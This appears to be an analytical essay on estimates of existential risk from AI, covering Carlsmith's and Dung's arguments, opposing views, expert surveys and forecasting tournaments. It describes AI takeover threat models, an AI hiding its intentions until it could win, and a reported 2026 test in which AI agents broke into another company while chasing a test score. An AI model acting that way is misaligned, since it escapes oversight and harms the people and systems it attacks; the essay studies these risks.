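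In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He could have done so without becoming more pessimistic about every step. Companies now sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and they compete hard to improve them. If we treat the feasibility of APS systems and the incentive to build them as certain, and keep his original figures for the other four steps, the overall probability is 9.9%.

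Carlsmith warns readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying the six figures compounds small disagreements, so someone who puts each figure a quarter lower than Carlsmith does gets a total of 0.9%.

### Whether more steps push the answer down

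Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a low overall probability even when every step is likely. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the misuse of this effect the "multiple-stage fallacy". A writer can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a modest probability.

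In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance of passing each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

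The same could be true of AI. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, three failures each have an independent 80% chance: developers release unsafe systems, the systems do enormous damage, and people fail to regain control. If it is easy, each has an independent 10% chance. Overall, each failure has a 45% chance, and multiplying the three 45% figures gives 9%. But the probability that all three happen is about 26%, nearly all of it from the case where control is hard. The correct figures to multiply are the probabilities of each failure given the earlier ones, which are 45%, 72% and 79%. They rise because each failure is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next failure more likely.

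Carlsmith's figures don't rise like this. He puts the probability of permanent disempowerment at only 40%, even after AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage. That may be reasonable, since people could suffer that much damage and still control nearly everything. But a reader who thinks such a disaster would show that nobody knew how to control AI should choose a higher probability.

Carlsmith accepts that people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps coming true and are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. He replies that using fewer steps is also risky, because a single broad claim can hide several conditions that must all hold. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps: people can build APS systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again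 about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent. A better check would be to ask separate groups of people for estimates, giving each group a different number of steps.

Carlsmith also notes that the conclusion could be true even if some of the steps are false. For example, people might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong economic incentive. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He also gives reasons his estimate may be too high. He suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI with are already worried about it.

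### Several routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's total covers only AI that seeks power. It leaves out deliberate misuse of AI by people and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Although each extra step that a route to catastrophe requires makes that route less likely, adding other routes raises the overall probability. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, humanity would have a 0.95³ chance of avoiding all of them, or about 86%, so the total risk would be about 14%.

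The routes are probably not independent, because they share causes. All of them require very capable AI, and a race between companies or countries would make developers careless about theft, testing and the social effects of their products. Suppose such a race has a 20% chance of happening, each of the three routes then has a separate 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and none of them does without a race. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 12%, compared with about 14% if the routes were independent. If the three catastrophes only ever happened together, it would be 5%.

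One catastrophe could also prevent another. A dictator with firm control of the world's AI might stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous system. If no two of the three routes could happen together, their probabilities of 5% each would add up to 15%, which is the most they can contribute however they are related. Forecasters can also easily count the same event twice. If a thief stole a power-seeking AI and lost control of it, one forecaster might call the result misuse and another power-seeking.

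### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung defends a bolder conclusion than Carlsmith's, that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, someone will.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.
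4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung invites readers to choose their own probabilities. Because the premises logically imply the conclusion, a consistent reader must consider the conclusion at least as likely as all the premises being true together. A reader who considers the fifth premise certain and gives each of the other four 80% gets a minimum of 41% for disempowerment. To make disempowerment more likely than not on these premises alone, the reader would need to give each of those four slightly more than 84%.

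Dung's argument differs from Carlsmith's most in how it defines "capable". Dung counts AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This makes the fifth premise nearly true by definition but the first much harder to establish, because the AI would have to overcome everyone's resistance, including that of any AI systems helping people. Carlsmith treats whether AI would overcome this resistance as a separate step and assigns it a probability of 40%.

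Dung supports the first premise by arguing that humans dominate other mammals because of their superior minds, and that AI systems would have further advantages, such as the ability to copy themselves and share information almost instantly. Carlsmith finds the comparison with other species suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence many features of the AI they build.

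Dung's third premise requires only one developer to make a mistake. If people built 100 such systems and each had an independent 3% chance of being misaligned, there would be a 95% chance of at least one misaligned system. Carlsmith's corresponding step is more demanding because it requires safe systems to be *much* harder to build. But relying on large numbers of systems makes it harder for Dung to show that any one of them could win, since a single misaligned system among 100 might have to defeat the other 99.

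Dung allows 30 more years than Carlsmith, which makes Dung's premises about building AI easier to accept. Dung's conclusion is also only about disempowerment, so he doesn't need Carlsmith's final step, though he thinks disempowerment would most likely take the form of extinction.

### The case that catastrophe is the default

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Instead of multiplying probabilities, they compare their conclusion to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but nearly every path leads to the same result. On this view, survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If it required four, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones had gone right, humanity would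 have a 24% chance of surviving.

Their argument is roughly that training can give an AI system motives only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sugar because sugary food provided energy, and humans later invented sweeteners that provide almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with strange aims would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive, and that people would lose any conflict with it.

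Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people couldn't learn from losing control of a superintelligence, because nobody would be left to study what went wrong. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but they could do this only with AI too weak to defeat humanity. The methods they developed on those weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a much stronger one.

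This is a good reason for caution, but it depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If many systems improved gradually, people might see increasingly severe failures and have time to respond, as Carlsmith expects. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system that expected to lose would have a reason to behave well until it could win. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen, even long after a system's release, but considers it a fairly specific kind of behaviour. The system would have to care about the distant future, gain a lot by waiting, and hide its intentions from people looking for them.

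The comparison with evolution is also inconclusive. Developers can at least test a system and retrain it if they find the wrong motives, whereas evolution had no way to do this with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case that present methods could produce dangerous motives than that those methods almost certainly would.

They disagree with Carlsmith mainly about what happens once people build the technology. If he kept his figures for feasibility and incentives but assigned 95% to each of the other four steps, his total would rise from 5% to 42%. Given that people could build APS systems and had strong incentives to do so, the probability of catastrophe would then be 81%, compared with 10% on his original figures.

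### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They describe AI remaining normal in this sense as the median outcome and don't put a probability on the alternatives.

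They argue in part that powerful technologies take decades to change society. Narayanan gives an example in a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). When factory owners first got electricity, many replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The benefits came only when they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which took about 40 years and required changes in training, hiring and labour law. He expects AI to follow a similar process, in which companies turn models into products, people learn to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work.

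Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people can control AI without aligning it, meaning without giving it the right aims, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it while it runs, and give it access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to protecting people from fraudulent emails. Trying to build a word processor that refuses to write such emails would be hopeless, but email filters and web browsers can stop most of them from doing harm.

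Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI. A system that improved its own program would still need permission to run a drug trial or control a power station. This argument is stronger against a sudden takeover than a slow one, because people might grant those permissions one at a time over many years, for good commercial reasons.

Slow adoption doesn't rule out a catastrophe this century. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" but expects the effects of AI to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what would follow that world. So even if they are right about the next 30 years, people could still lose control of AI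 in the 2070s.

### Where the two views part

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people could contain a highly capable AI system with the wrong aims. They don't claim that AI will stop improving, and they don't rely on developers to give it the right aims. They would give much lower probabilities to two steps in Carlsmith's argument, a trillion dollars of damage and permanent disempowerment, even if safe systems turned out to be hard to build.

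The answer depends partly on how capable the system could become. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, identifies recursive self-improvement as the key point of disagreement. The group expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that present judgements about its limits would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their guide that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

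The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are useful while AI is about as capable as people, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. It compares the problem to computer security, where a good password will stop an ordinary thief but not a determined national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies themselves don't rely only on secure computers, because they also need to know that their own staff are loyal. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because an intelligence agency already has money, buildings and thousands of employees, whereas a misaligned AI would have to acquire its resources while people were watching it.

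The two sides also disagree about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to cautious institutions such as hospitals, where one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

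Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about doctors, but the risk of catastrophe depends much more on other users. The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can start using a new model internally as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret. This leaves a significant gap in an argument about catastrophic risk, because armed forces have strong reasons to give AI access to weapons and to move faster than their rivals.

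### The events of 2026

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, attributes this to the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks that talk of rogue superintelligent minds distorts people's understanding of AI, and says similar waves of alarm have occurred about once a year since 2023. The attack is better evidence about what AI can do than the resignation, which directly shows only that someone with inside knowledge is very worried.

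OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. This counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims, that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Monitoring didn't work well either, since OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better isolation, an ordinary control, would probably have prevented the attack. But their argument requires companies to use such controls reliably, and OpenAI didn't, despite being one of the most experienced AI companies in the world.

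The attack supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI can pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody approved, but it gives much less support to their conclusion. The agents seem to have been pursuing a test score, they didn't gain lasting control of anything, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. People could also learn from the failure, which is the kind of correction Carlsmith hopes for. Yudkowsky and Soares would say this won't be possible with superintelligence, and no incident involving weaker systems can show whether they are right.

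The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the AI Futures Project's forecast more believable. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that the view of AI as normal technology is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. It draws on case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. So the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan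 and Kapoor expect would prove them wrong has not happened, though it looks closer than it did in 2025.

In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction will soon be easier to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public, and it estimates that they will match superforecasters by mid-2027 if the trend continues. Matching the best individuals would not refute the prediction, but going on to meaningfully outperform trained teams would.

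Some people accept only part of the pessimistic view. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the view into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed. Someone could therefore agree that AI will eventually improve itself far beyond human ability but expect this to take 40 years.

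If you can't decide between these views, you could average them, weighting each by how likely you think it is to be right. Suppose you give Yudkowsky and Soares's view a weight of 10% and take it to imply a 90% chance of catastrophe this century. You give Carlsmith's view a weight of 40% and take it to imply a 10% chance, and you give Narayanan and Kapoor's a weight of 50% and take it to imply a 0.5% chance. The average is about 13%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the view you consider least likely. If you cut the weight on Yudkowsky and Soares's view from 10% to 1% and gave the difference to Narayanan and Kapoor's, the average would fall to about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities.

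## Expert forecasts of catastrophe and how far to trust them

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from how often houses have burned down. Humanity has never died out, but its long survival is evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. Critch and Krueger applied Laplace's rule to 100 centuries without a natural extinction and put the chance of one in the next century at just under 1%.

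The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every chance of extinction per century between 0 and 100% is equally believable. Let p be that chance. The chance of surviving n centuries in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny if p is large, so a long record of survival makes high values of p hard to believe. Averaging the possible values of p, each weighted by how well it fits the record, gives

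∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Critch and Krueger call this a "naive" use of the rule and treat 1% as a maximum. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because our species has existed for about 200,000 years rather than 10,000. With 2,000 safe centuries, the rule gives 0.05%. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the longer record without Laplace's starting assumption. They calculated that humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years if nature had a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending humanity each year. The annual risk is therefore probably lower, which would put the natural risk below about 0.1% per century.

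None of these figures measures the risk from a new technology. Someone who has driven a car for 30 years without an accident has learned very little about how safe they would be on a motorcycle. If we apply Laplace's rule to advanced AI anyway, n is 0, because people have lived alongside it for zero centuries, and the rule gives 50%. That number contains no information about AI, since it is the average of the values the rule assumes at the start. Counting in years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a chance of about 1 in 6 for the next year alone, which is no more meaningful.

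### Surveys of AI researchers

Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, people have asked experts instead. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

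The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% in the previous survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers.

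The average is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. For example, if five people answered 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, the median would be 10% and the average about 18%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers in the latest survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

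The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If 1 in 50 of them had instead answered below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too. The average, which doesn't jump this way, rose only about two percentage points.

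People often misquote the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered disempowerment, which everyone might survive, and a single combined answer doesn't show how much of the 10% a researcher would assign to extinction. A researcher who thinks gradual disempowerment is fairly likely and extinction nearly impossible could answer 10%.

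### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, and worded the question in two ways. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. A LessWrong post, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, notes that earlier surveys produced a similar gap, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

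The wording affects forecasts of catastrophe as well. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Other researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause such an outcome for any reason, and their median was 5%. These answers are inconsistent as a set of probabilities, because the second question includes the catastrophes covered by the first. No individual necessarily contradicted themselves, since each group answered a different question. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the event easier to imagine.

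Despite these inconsistencies, the surveys are good evidence that many people who know the technology take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. If researchers had all thought the danger was absurd, no wording would have produced a median of 5% or 10%. But the surveys are much weaker evidence that the probability is 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

### Who answers

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited didn't take part. Those who did may have been unusually worried. If the others would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6%, a third of the published figure. The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies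 were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks critics underestimate how sound they are. She wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer common misunderstandings about the method before the latest results came out. Her surveys are better than most of the alternatives. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, describes an audience at Harvard University who answered a slightly altered version of her question before hearing a discussion of the subject. Their average was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023, but people who attend an event about existential risk are more likely than most to be worried about it.

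Some newer polls are too small to add much. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. Colleagues influence one another, so the three professors' answers shouldn't count as independent judgements.

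The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. A researcher can reasonably hold both views, just as someone can expect an operation to succeed and still think it might kill the patient. But "a major risk" could mean a 1% chance of extinction to one researcher and 30% to another. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but this also reveals little about the probabilities they had in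 mind.

Existential risk is not most researchers' main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were seriously concerned that AI would help spread false information over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These results are consistent with a median forecast of 10%, because people can think a catastrophe is likely enough to guard against while worrying more often about other harms.

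### The forecasting tournament

Experts on AI may know a lot about the technology but very little about judging probabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with each skill in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and specialists in various dangers made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

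The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the tournament's low estimates, a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century and a 2.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe. These were the medians of the 89 superforecasters. The AI specialists put extinction at about 3% and catastrophe at 12%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's extinction estimate as "near 3 per cent", which is the specialists' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

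Some forecasters who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be very hard to organise, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. The RAND team later raised the same difficulty. These arguments are a reason to think extinction is less likely than catastrophe, but not a reason to think people will stay in control. The tournament would count a world in which AI ruled 8 billion healthy people as neither catastrophe nor extinction, so the tournament's figures can be too low as estimates of existential risk even if they are accurate answers to the questions asked.

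One purpose of the tournament was to see whether debate would bring the two groups' views closer together, but it mostly didn't. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, few participants changed their views, and the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for the superforecasters. Sharing evidence usually reduces disagreement when people disagree because they have different information. These participants may instead have started from different beliefs about how quickly the world can change, which a few months of debate could hardly settle.

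The debates may also have been poor. A participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten said that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't really one, and that the discussion was barely better than ordinary internet argument. He also said that one member of his group maintained that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. This is one person's account of one group, but it is a reason to doubt the quality of the deliberation behind the superforecasters' number.

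In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The organisers measured this skill because they could score it immediately, whereas nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then. This correlation is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because a person can be good at guessing what colleagues believe even when the colleagues are wrong.

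### The 2026 panel

In spring 2026, the institute also asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about catastrophe. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's medians. The table compares them with the tournament's figures for the same kind of event, an AI-caused disaster that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
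|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022, the specialists' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', but in 2026 the experts' estimate was only about twice the superforecasters'. The panel and the tournament surveyed different experts, so the fall from 12% to 5% doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although the time left had shrunk from eight years to four. It is still only 1 in 1,000, but a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the expected toll is about 800,000 deaths.

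Panel members thought the most likely causes were engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI makes worse, and AI that escapes human control. One of the less worried forecasters thought any disaster on this scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. The panel's figures therefore include misuse and war as well as power-seeking AI, the only risk Carlsmith's estimate covers.

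Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the danger would be much lower if AI improved slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled to 10% when they were told to assume rapid progress by 2030. Under the same assumption, their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, so they attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

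Some panel members gave low probabilities because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed 10% of humanity. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that a low forecast therefore doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary, since the forecaster may have assumed that governments would regulate.

The definition of catastrophe makes an even larger difference than the choice of forecasters. In a study that IDM describes, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts thought that 18 of these risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, while the institute's experts gave a 0.3% chance for the same date. The MIT study counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as Hurricane Katrina did), or severely damaged democracy or privacy. The institute's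 threshold was 800 million deaths, so both results could be right.

### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts on a dashboard (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models estimate a less than 0.5% chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. They estimate an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050.

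These forecasts deserve some respect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Policymakers most need answers to conditional questions, such as how far a particular law would reduce the risk. The models were also trained on text that includes people's published forecasts, so their agreement with a human panel is not independent confirmation.

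The dashboard has one advantage over a single number for extinction, which is that it also covers smaller events, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. If these happen much more often than the models predict, people will have reason to distrust the models' estimates of larger disasters too. Harford thinks we might learn something about large losses from small ones, though a run of small accidents could also lead people to build better defences.

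### Individual estimates

Prominent researchers usually give higher numbers than the panels do. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at "greater than 10%", as paraphrased in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

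The institute's dashboard announcement says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But his remark in September 2025 was about things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. Newspapers also changed Hubinger's forecast. The Irish Times replaced "the next decade" with "by 2030", which shortened the period from ten years to about four. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years, but more than 2% a year over four.

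Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times the 0.88% that the panel's superforecasters gave in 2026, even though theirs is for a less severe event and allows 14 more years for it. The two estimates can't both be about right. Hubinger has seen unreleased models and works on their safety, so he may know of dangers that outsiders don't. But people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and then work among others who share that fear. Yann LeCun, who also knows the technology very well, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown.

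The warnings grew more urgent in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that "kills very large numbers of people" or of someone overthrowing the government. METR's Ajeya Cotra expected that AI systems could easily defeat humanity in a conflict after a period of self-improvement. Mother Jones notes that such people form a small community, and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Warnings from people who read the same reports and discuss them together are weaker evidence than the same number of warnings from people who don't know each other.

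Individual estimates are therefore best treated as opinions from informed people. They can alert outsiders to a risk worth investigating, but before taking drastic action, people will want the experts to examine the risk directly.

### Whether anyone is good at this

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, thinks the range of forecasts shows how little anyone knows. She mentions nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Their forecast differs from the tournament's partly because it covers a longer period. If the annual risk is constant, 30.5% by 2200 is equivalent to about 15% by 2100, which is still seven times the 2.1% that the superforecasters gave to a catastrophe that might kill only a tenth of humanity. Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but if anyone's knowledge is as limited as she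 argues, she has little basis for that judgment.

Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more reliable by having people make precise predictions with deadlines, then checking who was right. This can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check. Even for disasters that leave survivors, very small probabilities are hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 separate dangers a 3% chance, and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If none happens, the second forecaster looks better, because that result had a 68% chance on their figures and a 5% chance on the first forecaster's. But this test requires 100 comparable dangers, and humanity will develop advanced AI only once.

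Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, such as whether a government will fall. Their main lesson from such questions is that dramatic change is rarer than people expect. That lesson is usually useful, but it could mislead them about a technology that changes the world quickly.

Forecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt their estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected this to take much longer. The specialists' forecast was closer, which counts slightly in favour of their higher estimates of risk.

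The 2026 panel may be repeating the mistake. Its experts expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If a model completes half of 16-hour tasks, and its success falls with task length at the rate assumed earlier, it already completes 80% of four-hour tasks. At the recent pace, going from four hours to eight would take about four months rather than four years.

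Experts who underestimate AI progress may underestimate the danger by less. Assuming faster progress, the panel's experts raised their estimate for 2100 from 5% to 10%. A reader who thinks the experts are wrong only about the speed of progress should therefore use 10%. To reach 50% or 90%, the reader would also have to think the experts are wrong about how well people can control AI.

Even careful organisations can misdescribe their forecasts. The institute asked its panel what share of members would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. This was wrong because someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a reader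 welcomes the institute's decision to correct the wording after critics pointed out the error.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. In September 2026, when such numbers were in the news every day, they republished the essay with a new introduction as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They say the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and mainly make vague fears look like measurements. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable for other questions.

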